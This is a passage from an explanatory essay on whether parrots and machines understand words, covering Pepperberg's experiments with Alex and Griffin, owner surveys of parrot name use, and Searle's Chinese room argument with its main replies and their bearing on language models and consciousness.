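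Pepperberg took several precautions against this in the study of "same" and "different". The examiners had never trained Alex on those words, and a student who took no part in the testing chose the questions and put them in random order. Pepperberg sat in a corner with her back to Alex and repeated aloud what she heard him say. She could hear the question but could not see the objects, so she didn't know which word to expect. Each session included only one or two of these questions, mixed in with others such as "How many?", so Alex could not settle into a routine of three possible answers.

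The examiner who asked the question could still have cued Alex, because they could see the objects and work out the answer. A student might have helped him by unknowingly starting to mouth "shape". But Hans needed only a signal to stop, whereas Alex would have needed a different signal for each word. Pepperberg thanks twelve people as secondary trainers, and it seems unlikely that they all gave the same signals by accident. Testing Alex with an examiner who could not see the objects would have settled the question.

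A more serious weakness is that the results on sameness, absence and number words all come from one bird, Alex, in one laboratory. He died in 2007, so nobody can repeat the tests on him. If the results are sound, they show that a parrot can do these things, but not that parrots in general can.

### Griffin and other grey parrots

Pepperberg's later parrot Griffin had also learned to name a dozen objects and identify five colours and six shapes, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Polly want a vocabulary?* (2013). One experiment with him shows that a parrot's failure to say a word is poor evidence that it hasn't learned it. A single trainer named objects for Griffin in 50 sessions, and he never said the words. He used them after two or three sessions with a model to demonstrate their use. Pepperberg infers that he had already learned the words but did not know what to do with them.

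Griffin also did well on tests that don't require words. In one, an experimenter hides one reward in each of two pairs of cups, then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must hold a reward, while each cup in the second pair has only an even chance of holding one. The Harvard Gazette (2019) reports that Griffin chose the certain cup, which children of two and a half do not manage to do.

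Other experiments with grey parrots rule out one simpler explanation for such choices, that the birds just avoid whichever food they last saw. The experimenter hid two foods in two cups, then took one food out and showed it to the bird, which went to the other cup. *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* (2019) describes a control in which the experimenter took the same food out of a pocket instead, and the birds chose at random. This supports Musser's claim that animals can make inferences without being able to state them.

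Some evidence from birds outside Pepperberg's group also suggests that Alex was not the only parrot with a concept of sameness. In *Abstract concept formation in African grey parrots*, four grey parrots learned to match cards by colour, shape or number after training with only eight cards. All four did equally well with completely new cards. Cards with the same number of elements looked different, so the birds could not match them by appearance alone. They seem to have had a concept of sameness without having a word for it.

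### Parrots at home and in the wild

Most talking parrots have never been studied in a laboratory. Colbert-White and colleagues (2011) studied the speech of Cosmo, a grey parrot who lived with a professor, and concluded that it "approaches functional use". This study also covered only one bird. To learn about larger numbers of parrots, researchers have had to ask their owners.

For *Name use by companion parrots* (2026), Benedict, Groiss and colleagues collected owners' reports of the words or phrases used by 884 parrots. Of these birds, 413 used names, but the owners described the context for only 170 of them. The researchers judged that 88 birds, from 30 species, had used a name for the right person or animal at least once, and that 42 had used a name for only one individual. One bird said "goodnight" with the correct name to each of its companions, in whatever order they went to bed. Owners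 reported that at least ten birds asked for particular people only when those people were absent.

The same survey also includes many examples of parroting in the ordinary sense. Many birds greeted people with "Hi" followed by the bird's own name, evidently because people greeted them that way. Others called every dog by the name of one dog. A bird that shouts its own name to get attention may have learned that the sound works without understanding what a name is.

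Owners are biased witnesses because they remember when a parrot told the right dog to be quiet and forget when it said so to an empty room. Benedict and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say that the reports do not prove that parrots understand names. A survey's wording can add to this bias. The questionnaire behind *Comparing the productive vocabularies of grey parrots and young children* asked owners to include words for which they believed the parrot "knows what it says". Recruitment matters too, since talking parrots were over-represented among the 877 birds in *A survey of vocal mimicry in companion parrots*. The share of parrots that use names correctly is therefore unknown, but the reports are a good reason to run controlled tests on species other than greys.

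Wild parrots have calls that identify individuals, and a bird's companions can imitate its call to address it. But Benedict and colleagues note that nobody has yet found a clear case of a wild animal using names, partly because we still know little about what most animal signals convey.

### What kind of understanding is this?

If understanding a word means applying it correctly to new things and using it to answer different questions, Alex understood "color", "shape" and some number words. He could also combine descriptions. In a 1992 experiment that the bird-food company Lafeber describes on its website, researchers showed him seven objects at a time and asked about one of them, identifying it by two features, such as its shape and material. He named the remaining feature correctly in 76.5% of trials.

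Answering such questions takes little grammar. Alex's own phrases were fixed patterns with a slot to fill, such as "I want" followed by the name of a thing. None of these experiments tested whether he could distinguish two sentences with the same words in a different order. Pepperberg writes that no trained animal has acquired all the complexities of human language.

No one in these experiments asked Alex why he had said "color". When he was wrong, the examiner said "No!" and he tried again, so he responded to correction but did not defend or withdraw a claim. An inferentialist who requires speakers to give reasons can therefore deny that Alex understood his words. That standard would also exclude many two-year-olds, and it is much harder to meet than one that requires only that a speaker do more than repeat what it hears.

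Whether Alex *knew* that two triangles differed in colour is a separate question. If knowledge requires only reliability, he may have known it on many of the trials he got right, provided that a parrot can have beliefs. But he was not very reliable, since even on his better set of pairs his first answer was wrong in nearly one trial in five. If knowledge requires grounds that one can state, he did not know it.

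Alex's case shows that being a parrot isn't enough to explain why a bird fails to understand its words. A better explanation may be that the bird learned the sounds without any connection to things or to a use, as Alex did with his Korean numbers. Someone who calls a machine a parrot could mean that it has learned all its words this way, and the linguist Emily Bender, who helped coin "stochastic parrot", has said that she meant the verb "to parrot" and not the bird. But Alex could only recite his Korean numbers, whereas a language model can use number words to solve a sum it has not seen before.

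## Does the Chinese room show that no program can understand?

Alex could only recite his Korean numbers, so it is easy to believe that he did not understand them. Saying what is missing is harder when a machine uses words as well as a native speaker. The American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that such a machine might still understand nothing, because a person could carry out the same program without understanding a word.

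### Schank's programs and the room

Searle's main example was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked say he didn't, and Schank's programs could answer such questions too. The programs relied on a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants, which the programmers had written by hand.

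Searle had no objection to using such programs to test ideas about the mind, which he called weak AI. He objected to strong AI, the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it. Schank claimed that his program understood stories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he wrote in 1978 that by "understand" he meant that the program could build a linked causal chain of ideas representing what took place in the story. A program can do that without knowing what a hamburger is. By 2015 Schank thought that no computer understands what you tell it.

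To test strong AI, Searle asked what it would be like to do the computer's job. He imagined himself alone in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and could not tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him two more batches, along with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the first batch is a script, the second is a story and the third is a set of questions about the story, or that the symbols he hands back by following the rules are answers to those questions. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

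The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers the questions as any English speaker would. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he knows that the English story is about a hamburger and doesn't even know that the Chinese one is a story.

Turing had already described a "paper machine" for chess in 1948, a program written as plain-language instructions that someone could carry out by hand without knowing the game. It is hard to say who is playing when the person writing down the moves doesn't know that they are moves, but a game certainly takes place, and one side may win it. In chess, the right moves seem to be enough. Searle thought that language is different because the right words can come out even if nobody means anything by them.

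### The argument in steps

The simplest version of the argument assumes that strong AI is true and derives something false from it:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle denied only that running a program could be enough by itself to make a machine think. He regarded brains as machines that think, and he left open whether engineers could build a thinking machine from other materials.

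Some of his critics pointed out that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed, and said that he understood stories well in English, less well in French and still less well in German. But he understood nothing in Chinese, and he held that the computer was in the same position. By his standard, understanding requires knowing what the words mean, for example that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. If understanding requires only suitable answers, the room does understand, because the thought experiment stipulates that it gives them. An inferentialist might add that the room produced a reasonable inference from the story, "he did not eat it".

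In 1984 Searle stated a more general argument, which was meant to explain why the man in the room fails:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

Programs are formal in that their rules pick out symbols by shape, as the man in the room does and as a typesetter who knows no Greek can. Searle used the room to support the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The story supports this premise only if the man's failure to understand means that nothing else in the room understands either.

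### Does the whole room understand?

The most common objection is the systems reply. Its defenders grant that the man does not understand Chinese but say that he is only one part of a system, which also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. His job is like that of a computer's processor, which need not understand anything on its own for the whole system to understand. Similarly, you understand English even though no single neuron in your brain does.

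Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand it either, because the system is just a part of him.

This conclusion does not follow, because a part of a person can do things that the person cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, who says that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball. Very few cricketers could solve one on paper. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a similar point in his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr Jekyll. McCarthy wrote that everyone agrees Hyde does not understand Chinese, but that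 Jekyll does, provided he meets certain other conditions for understanding.

Searle considered the idea that the man might contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that is what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and a description of the process from his point of view can't settle whether carrying it out amounts to knowing anything more.

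Searle made a stronger objection when he said that defenders of the systems reply give no independent reason to think that the system understands. They point out that it has the right inputs and outputs and a program that connects them, but the dispute is about whether that is enough for understanding. He added that if it were, his stomach would understand things too, because we can describe digestion as information processing.

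The stomach is a poor comparison because it can't give fitting answers to questions about a burned hamburger. Searle responded that what counts as information depends on the observer, and that someone could choose to treat what goes into and comes out of a stomach as information. He later argued similarly that so many molecules move about in a wall that some pattern of their movements matches the structure of WordStar, an early word-processing program.

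David Chalmers, Ned Block and other philosophers replied that running a program takes more than matching one sequence of events. A computer running WordStar would have done something different if the typist had pressed another key, and the wall has no such dependable responses. The room has them, since its answer changes from no to yes if the story says that the man was delighted with his hamburger. This distinguishes the room from stomachs and walls, but it doesn't show that the room understands.

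### One program, two speakers

According to the virtual-mind reply, the running program may create a mind that understands Chinese and is distinct from both the man and the room, much as a games console creates characters who are not identical with the console. Defenders of this reply therefore do not have to say that the room understands Chinese, which many people find absurd. Tim Maudlin, Block and David Cole have all put forward versions of it. Cole also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the Chinese room.

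Cole noticed that Searle says very little about the conversation. Schank's programs answered a few questions about what happened in a restaurant, but a program that passes for a native speaker must also answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers will not give Searle's height or describe his breakfast, and his memories and opinions have no influence on them. So if anyone understands these questions, it is not Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about whether anyone else understands them.

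In a further example, one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers suggest a quite different life story and set of opinions from the Korean answers, and each apparent speaker denies knowing the other's language. The same mind cannot both know Korean and not know it, so if there are any minds here, there are two. They cannot both be identical with the one man in the room, or with the one system that produces all the answers. Cole concludes that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that realise them.

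The example is a good objection to Searle's inference, but it does not show that the room contains any mind besides his. A novelist can write letters from two characters who disagree about everything, and nobody thinks this creates two more minds. All the understanding in the letters is the novelist's. Searle could say the understanding in the Chinese and Korean answers likewise belongs to the programmers. Cole could reply that the novelist chose every sentence, whereas the programmers did not foresee the questions and may not know what the answers will be.

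Chatbots illustrate a problem with the virtual-mind reply. One language model can answer one user as a cheerful tutor and another as a gloomy detective, each with its own invented past. If consistent answers in character were enough for a mind, new minds would appear and vanish with every conversation. A defender can avoid this by requiring more than consistent answers, but must then say what else a mind requires. The physicist Roger Penrose found it very implausible that someone's pencil-and-paper calculations could produce an understanding that was no part of his own consciousness. This is only a judgement of plausibility, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the second mind exists, rather than just that Searle has not ruled it out.

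### The Turing test and other minds

Defenders of the Turing test, which Turing called the imitation game, count a computer that passes it as intelligent. The man in the room passes the test in Chinese, so if nothing in the room understands Chinese, the test does not detect understanding. Defenders reply that we have no better evidence that other people understand. You believe your neighbour understands English because of what she says and does, so they argue that you should believe the same of a computer that performs as well.

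Searle answered this other-minds reply by saying that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argued that if a program can run and produce its output without understanding, then understanding must be something more than the program and its output. He was right to separate a thing from the evidence for it, just as a fever is different from a thermometer reading even if the reading is all we have to go on. But his answer assumes that a program can pass the test without any understanding, so it is only as strong as the thought experiment meant to show this. It also leaves us without a way to tell who understands. In judging that people and animals do, Searle relied partly on their having bodies like ours, which raises the separate question of whether only living things can understand.

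The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle about how understanding could have evolved if Searle is right. Searle allows that a system could behave exactly as we do without understanding anything. Natural selection depends on what animals do, so it could not have favoured ancestors who understood over ancestors who only behaved as though they did. One answer is that evolution happened to produce the behaviour through understanding, although another way would have worked equally well. This answer is coherent, but it makes understanding seem much less useful than most of us think it is.

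In 2002 the AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt distinguished the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test must understand from the thesis that a computer can be programmed to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. They thought that Searle had refuted the first but that his argument did not affect the second. Searle would have rejected both if the program alone is supposed to supply the understanding. But people who think a chatbot understands them usually treat its answers as good evidence rather than proof, and a single imaginary case in which the evidence misleads does not make it worthless.

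Asking a machine whether it understands does not help settle the question. When someone asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it understood English words, it answered yes. When asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it also answered yes, and added that it did not truly understand meaning. Its training text very probably included both statements by people that they understood English and explanations of Searle's argument, so it could have produced both answers whether or not it understood anything.

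### Is the room too slow to judge?

A few critics even doubt that the man fails to understand Chinese. Larry Hauser accused Searle of moving from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing", although people can be wrong about their own minds. It is logically possible that the man understands Chinese without realizing it, but this is hard to believe. If somebody outside passed him a note in Chinese warning that the building was on fire, he would look up the symbols and hand back a suitable reply, but he would not know to leave.

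It is more plausible that we misjudge the room as a whole. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called Searle's story an "intuition pump", meaning a story designed to produce a feeling of certainty instead of giving reasons. The picture of someone leafing through a rulebook may mislead us by making the work look small. If a language model has 100 billion weights and uses each of them once for every token, a man who did one multiplication a second and never slept would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single token.

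Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that cannot understand events in time to respond to them is not intelligent in any practical sense. Maudlin disagreed, and he seems to be right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. But the room's slowness is still a good reason to distrust our impression of it, since nobody has ever watched anything like it.

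In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) used an example from physics to show how such an impression can be wrong. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. They imagine a critic who moves a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, so there should be light, but the room stays dark. The critic concludes that electric and magnetic forces are not sufficient for light. The waves are there, but their frequency is too low for human eyes by a factor of about a million billion.

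Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese. They also doubted that rule-following programs would ever think, because those programs did badly at things that brains do quickly. But they objected that Searle could not know his premise, that syntax is insufficient for semantics, just because the room seems to contain no understanding. They added that this premise nearly repeats his conclusion and already provides 90 percent of the support for it.

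The comparison with light supports the claim that Searle has not proved his case, but it gives much less support to the claim that the room understands. Maxwell's critic was mistaken because light is electromagnetic, as physicists later established. Nobody has a comparable theory of understanding from which we could work out what to look for in the room.

Cole offers a thought experiment that pushes our intuitions in the opposite direction. He imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and aware of the chemicals it receives and releases. The neurons would find it incredible that these exchanges could produce someone who understands English. If they could think only in Chinese, they might truthfully add that none of them knew any English, but that wouldn't show that Cole didn't understand it. The man in the room may be no better placed than the neurons to judge whether his work produces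 understanding.

### Can syntax produce semantics?

The Churchlands' comparison assumes that a program might have undiscovered effects, as magnets did. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) denied this. Electromagnetic radiation is a physical phenomenon with causes and effects that scientists can investigate. A program's symbols have no essential physical properties, because the same program can run on silicon chips or, in his example, on old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills. He therefore thought that there was nothing hidden in the syntax to discover. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he called it a "simple logical truth" that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

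It is a logical truth about the formal systems that logicians study. Someone who invents a set of symbols and rules for rearranging them has not yet given the symbols any meaning. But a computer that is running a program is a physical object, and its states cause other states. Chalmers makes the difference vivid with a parody of the 1984 argument:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
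3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. So carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

A printed recipe is not crumbly, but a cook who follows it causes physical changes that produce something crumbly. Similarly, a computer can add two and two by running a program that could not do so sitting on a shelf. The parody shows that the 1984 argument, as worded, does not establish that what is true of programs in the abstract is also true of machines that run them.

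Searle could answer that a cake is crumbly because of its ingredients as well as its recipe, and that following the same steps with wet clay would not produce a cake. He similarly argued that one can always run the same program on something that obviously lacks the brain's causal powers, such as a system of water pipes. Crumbliness depends on what a thing is made of, whereas a game of chess depends only on how the moves are organised, so people can play it with wooden pieces, by post or on a screen. Chalmers thinks that having a mind is like chess. Searle compared it to digestion, since a computer simulation of a stomach will not digest a pizza. Neither the 1984 argument nor the parody shows which comparison is right.

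The premise that programs are purely syntactic is also ambiguous. It may mean that a program's rules refer only to the shapes of symbols, or that the symbols have no meaning. Georges Rey, another of Searle's critics, points out that the symbols can have meanings even if the rules never refer to those meanings. A payroll program sorts names by their letters alone, but each name still stands for an employee. Searle would reply that the names stand for employees only because people use them that way, while a thought can be about somebody without such outside help. To decide whether a machine's symbols could be about things without our help, we would first need to know what connects a word to the world.

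### Does it matter that a language model learns its rules?

Searle discussed programs whose rules people had written. Nobody writes the rules of a language model, because training sets its weights automatically. Two recent writers think this weakens or even destroys his argument.

In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, a 2026 preprint, Chang-Eop Kim argues that the Chinese room is persuasive because of how it pictures a program. A designer has written the rules in advance, the symbols are isolated from one another, so that "mountain" and "river" have no systematic relationship, and the person applying the rules has no idea what kind of subject he is dealing with. Kim thinks this was a fair picture of AI in 1980 but does not fit systems that learn. Inside a trained model, related words acquire related patterns of activity, and in some experiments a model could report on a concept that researchers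 had planted in it. Kim concludes that we can no longer rely on the old picture to show that models don't understand, though he does not claim that this refutes Searle or proves that they do.

In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, the American journalist Robert Wright says Searle's claim that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics" was arguably true of the programs of 1980 but is false of language models. He describes a graph that plots animals by how deadly and how fast they are. A tiger might be at (10, 10), a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a scorpion at (5, 2). During training, a language model builds something like this graph with thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings end up close together. Wright calls it a "semantic space" and says it gives the model a way to map words onto meanings.

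Searle, who died in 2025, had answered an earlier version of this objection. He said from the start that his argument applied to any program, and in 1990 he extended it to neural networks, which include language models. He imagined a gym full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of one element in the network. Together they produce correct answers in Chinese, but none of them understands a word of it. One man could also do all the work alone, because a single machine working step by step can compute anything that many machines working at the same time can.

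We can update the room in the same way. The man now has tables of numbers instead of a rulebook. He converts each Chinese character into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds as instructed, and converts the result back into a character. His tables include the coordinates of "tiger", but he doesn't know that they have anything to do with an animal. He could even carry out the training by hand, since that too is a fixed procedure. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so the premise that Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese still holds with the newer technology.

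If the book contains arbitrary instructions, it is natural to suppose that the man is the only thing in the room that could understand. This is less natural if the tables place tigers near lions and both far from teapots. Kim and Wright have therefore strengthened the systems reply, but they have not found a new reply to the argument, and Wright's statement that it is "dead" is too strong.

The old picture may also have been richer than Kim suggests. Searle stipulated that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, and a rulebook that could answer any question about mountains and rivers would have to connect them in many ways. Schank's restaurant scripts, as Searle described them, already connected food with ordering and paying. The picture still fits in one respect, because developers normally fix a model's weights before they release it, just as the programmers finish the rulebook before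 the man starts work.

Learning could matter for a different reason, namely the history it gives a model's internal states. Suppose a programmer typed in 100 billion random numbers that happened to match the weights of a trained model exactly. The two models would give the same answers through the same internal process. If only a program's operation matters, either both understand or neither does. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state has genuine content only if it has the right history, and he thought that a perfect copy of a person created by lightning in a swamp would have no real beliefs. On this view, the trained model might have acquired the right history by learning, while its accidental twin's states would be meaningless. But anyone who accepts this view has accepted part of Searle's conclusion, because if the twin runs the same program and understands nothing, running the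 program is not enough for understanding.

### What follows from the man's ignorance?

The Chinese room bears on knowledge as well as understanding. If people outside ask in Chinese whether two plus two is four, the man may hand back a true answer. He knows that two plus two is four, but he does not know that he has just said so. If the rules are reliable, the people outside can still learn from his answers, as they can learn the temperature from a thermometer, even if nothing inside the room knows what the answers say.

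To conclude that nothing in the room knows or understands Chinese, Searle needs a premise that links the man's failure to understand to everything else in the room. One candidate is that any understanding a program produces must belong to whoever carries out its steps. If that were true of brains, you could understand English only if your neurons did. Another is that understanding has to be conscious, and that the man's consciousness is the only one in the room. The 1980 article argued mainly about understanding and intentionality, but by 2010 Searle was saying the argument demonstrated that running a program is not enough for consciousness or intentionality. The second premise is more plausible, but Searle would have to defend it separately, because the man cannot tell by introspection whether there is another consciousness in the room.

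Searle's critics have described several things that might understand Chinese even if the man does not, including the whole system and a mind that the program creates. But the only reason they give to believe that any of these does understand is the room's good answers, which Searle granted from the start.

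## Must a thing be alive or conscious to understand?

A thing is conscious if it has experiences, meaning that it feels like something to be that thing. The man in the Chinese room cannot tell whether his work produces a second consciousness, so Searle needed another reason to deny that it does. He held that brains produce consciousness and understanding through physical powers that no program has. Others go further and say that only a living thing with something to lose can mean anything by its words.

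### From understanding to consciousness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's original argument does not directly support his later conclusion about consciousness. But that conclusion fits what he had written in 1979, that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional states, though he admitted that he did not know how to demonstrate this.

Searle also distinguished two ways of being about something. A shopping list has what he called derived intentionality, because it is about eggs only if somebody reads it that way. A wish for eggs is about eggs whether or not anyone interprets it, which he called original intentionality. He thought that a state with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious, a condition that allows for the beliefs you hold while asleep. On this view a computer's states have only derived intentionality, like the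 shopping list, however sophisticated its program.

Dennett replied that Searle had confused the claim that syntax cannot produce meaning with the claim that it cannot produce *awareness* of meaning. If only the second is true, a machine's states might mean something even though the machine is aware of nothing. Dennett also denied that anyone has original intentionality, because he thought we attribute beliefs to people, as we do to machines, to predict what they will do. That is harder to accept, since your wish for eggs does not seem to depend on anybody's predictions.

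### Brains and milk

Searle's own position, biological naturalism, is that processes among neurons cause conscious states, and that these states are features of the brain, although no single neuron has them. He compared producing mental states to lactation and photosynthesis. Nobody expects a computer model of the chemistry to produce milk or sugar, and he thought it equally odd to expect a computer model to produce a mind.

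Searle required that a machine have causal powers equal to the brain's, which is not quite the same as requiring that it be alive. He allowed that Martians might have minds although their brains were made of different stuff. He regarded this as a question for experiment, like whether photosynthesis can work without chlorophyll.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1980 that chemistry matters to milk because milk is a substance, which understanding is not. He asked whether Searle expected to detect understanding by titrating brain tissue, and whether the special power belongs to whole neurons, proteins or atoms. Searle admitted that he did not know how the brain produces mental states, and added that apparently nobody else did either. Without that knowledge, we cannot inspect a chip to see whether it has the power.

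Research on anaesthesia may eventually help settle the dispute between Searle and his critics. Some of it suggests that people lose consciousness when connections and the flow of information in the cortex break down. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that a finding that consciousness depends on this flow will favour Searle's critics, whereas a finding that it depends on lower-level biology would favour Searle. Even the first finding might not end the dispute, because a biological naturalist can answer that the flow of information in a brain is also a biological process.

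### Does a simulated storm wet anybody?

Searle pointed out that a rainstorm simulated on a computer gets nobody wet and a simulated fire burns nothing down. He asked why anyone would suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything.

The usual reply is that a simulation does have some of the properties of the thing it simulates. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator adding 317 and 482, its answer of 799 is as good as the calculator's. Chalmers calls a property an "organizational invariant" if it depends only on how a system's parts affect one another. Understanding may be such a property, even though wetness is not.

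Artificial legs and hearts, which often come up in this debate, show that other materials can perform a biological function. People with artificial legs walk, and few would say that they only simulate walking. But an artificial heart has to pump real blood, which a heart on a screen does not do, so these examples don't show that a simulation is enough.

People disagree even about whether a calculator adds. Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines do not literally add, and that we do the adding by using them. Anatoly Dneprov's 1961 Russian story "The Game" has a similar moral. In it, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium, each doing small sums with binary numbers and passing the results to a neighbour. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that this proves simulated thinking is not thinking.

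Yet the translation in the story is real, and a Russian reader could use it. If understanding is the ability to give suitable answers and draw correct conclusions, a good enough simulation has it, just as the stadium has a translation. If understanding includes a conscious experience of getting the point, we would first have to know whether experience is more like arithmetic, which a simulation actually performs, or more like rain, which it doesn't produce, and the storm comparison doesn't settle that.

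### Water pipes instead of neurons

In the brain-simulator reply, Searle's critics also proposed a computer programmed to reproduce every nerve firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. They argued that if the speaker understands the story, the computer must too, because it goes through the same steps.

Searle found this an odd thing for a defender of strong AI to say, because the point of strong AI was that we could explain the mind without studying the brain. He then changed the thought experiment so that the man works a huge system of water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse (the junction between two neurons) in the Chinese speaker's brain. When the man receives Chinese writing, he looks up which valves to open, and the right answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man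 nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

In the original room, the evidence was that Searle himself would not understand the symbols. Here the man only turns taps, and nobody thought he might be the one who understood, so the argument now rests on the feeling that plumbing cannot understand anything. The German philosopher Leibniz relied on the same feeling when he imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. Visitors would see parts pushing one another and nothing that could explain a perception. But visitors to an enlarged brain would see only squirts of chemicals, and Searle believed that brains do understand.

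Searle can reply that we know about brains from our own case and know nothing comparable about pipes. That is a good reason not to assume that the pipes understand, but it doesn't justify being sure that they don't.

Some philosophers took a position between Searle and his opponents. Andy Clark agreed with Searle that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, but he thought a system organised like the brain in much finer detail might know something about them. A language model does not copy a brain, so the brain-simulator reply could succeed and still tell us little about chatbots.

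### One neuron at a time

Pylyshyn imagined gradually replacing your brain cells with chips, each responding to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. You would go on talking just as you do now. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would at some point stop meaning anything by your words, which would be just noises the circuits made you produce. He offered this as a reason to reject Searle's view.

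Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, used the same procedure to argue about conscious experience ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red). His opponents are people who think that the all-silicon brain at the end would feel nothing. The two sides have to say different things as the work goes on:

1. After the first chip, both sides can say that nothing has changed. An opponent who thinks that consciousness vanishes all at once must pick a later chip that puts out the light, and explain why that one neuron made the difference.
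2. Halfway through, Chalmers says that your experience is as vivid as ever. An opponent who rejects a sudden end must say that it has faded. You look at a ripe tomato, see a dull pink and sincerely call it bright red. You cannot notice the change, because noticing would alter how your brain works, and the chips keep that the same.
3. After the last chip, Chalmers says that you are still there with all your experiences. His opponent says that a machine with your voice has taken your place.

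Chalmers thinks it very implausible that an alert, rational person could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that a brain's organisation fully determines what its owner experiences, whatever the brain is made of.

Searle later imagined the halfway stage differently. You feel yourself going blind and want to say so, but you hear your own voice, which you no longer control, say that you see a red object. This is hard to reconcile with Searle's claim that the brain causes our thoughts. The remaining neurons fire exactly as they did before, so it is unclear what would cause the new thought "I am going blind".

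Chalmers's opponents would do better to answer that your reports aren't evidence either way, because the chips guarantee that you will say "bright red" whatever happens to your experience. Chalmers could accept this, since his argument depends on how strange the halfway stage would be, not on what you say there. But that strangeness probably doesn't count for much when nobody has a theory of how any brain produces experience.

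The chips may also be impossible to make. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if every conscious system has neurons or similar cells, because the laws of nature may allow no other material to achieve the right organisation. Two brains with the same organisation would then have the same experiences, but nobody could build one out of silicon.

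Pylyshyn's question about meaning is easier than Chalmers's question about experience. Suppose chips have replaced half your neurons, and you tell a friend how to get to your hotel in Paris. She follows your directions and finds it. You can correct her if she confuses it with another hotel, and you can get there yourself. Anyone who insists that your word "Paris" no longer means anything has to hold that meaning depends on something that makes no difference to how anybody uses the word.

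### Having something at stake

Some philosophers think that copying the brain would leave out something more basic. Enactivists, including Evan Thompson and Alva Noë, hold that a mind grows out of the way a living body keeps itself going in its surroundings. For example, a bacterium that swims towards sugar needs the sugar to stay alive. The sugar is therefore good for it, which is a very simple way for something to matter to a creature. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, but no temperature is good or bad for it.

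Binswanger argues for a similar condition on different grounds in his work on goal-directed action. He holds that a living thing has goals because it must act to survive, whereas a guided missile heads for its target because its makers want it to. Rand had imagined an indestructible robot that nothing could harm or help, and argued that it could have no values.

It is less clear that the stakes have to be biological. According to an interviewer in e-flux (2024), the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio says that machines would need programmed equivalents of pain and death to develop anything like human intelligence. An engineer could try to meet this demanding condition, for example by building a robot that has to find electricity before its battery runs out and permanently loses its memory if it fails.

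An enactivist could object that the robot doesn't maintain and rebuild itself as a cell does, so its "death" is only a fault that we would regret. Functionalists would answer that a mental state is whatever plays a certain part in a system. Pain, for example, is a state that bodily damage typically causes and that its owner tries to end. On this view, the robot is hungry if one of its states plays the part that hunger plays in an animal, whether the robot runs on sugar or electricity.

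Having something at stake is not enough for understanding language, since the bacterium understands no words. It is also not obvious that each act of understanding requires it. Someone in despair who no longer cares whether she lives can still follow a proof that there is no largest prime number. An enactivist can reply that her body is still keeping her alive, and that she learned her words when things did matter to her. This reply makes it plausible that having lived as a creature with something at stake is part of how *people* come to understand, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to do so.

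### The debate of 2025 and 2026

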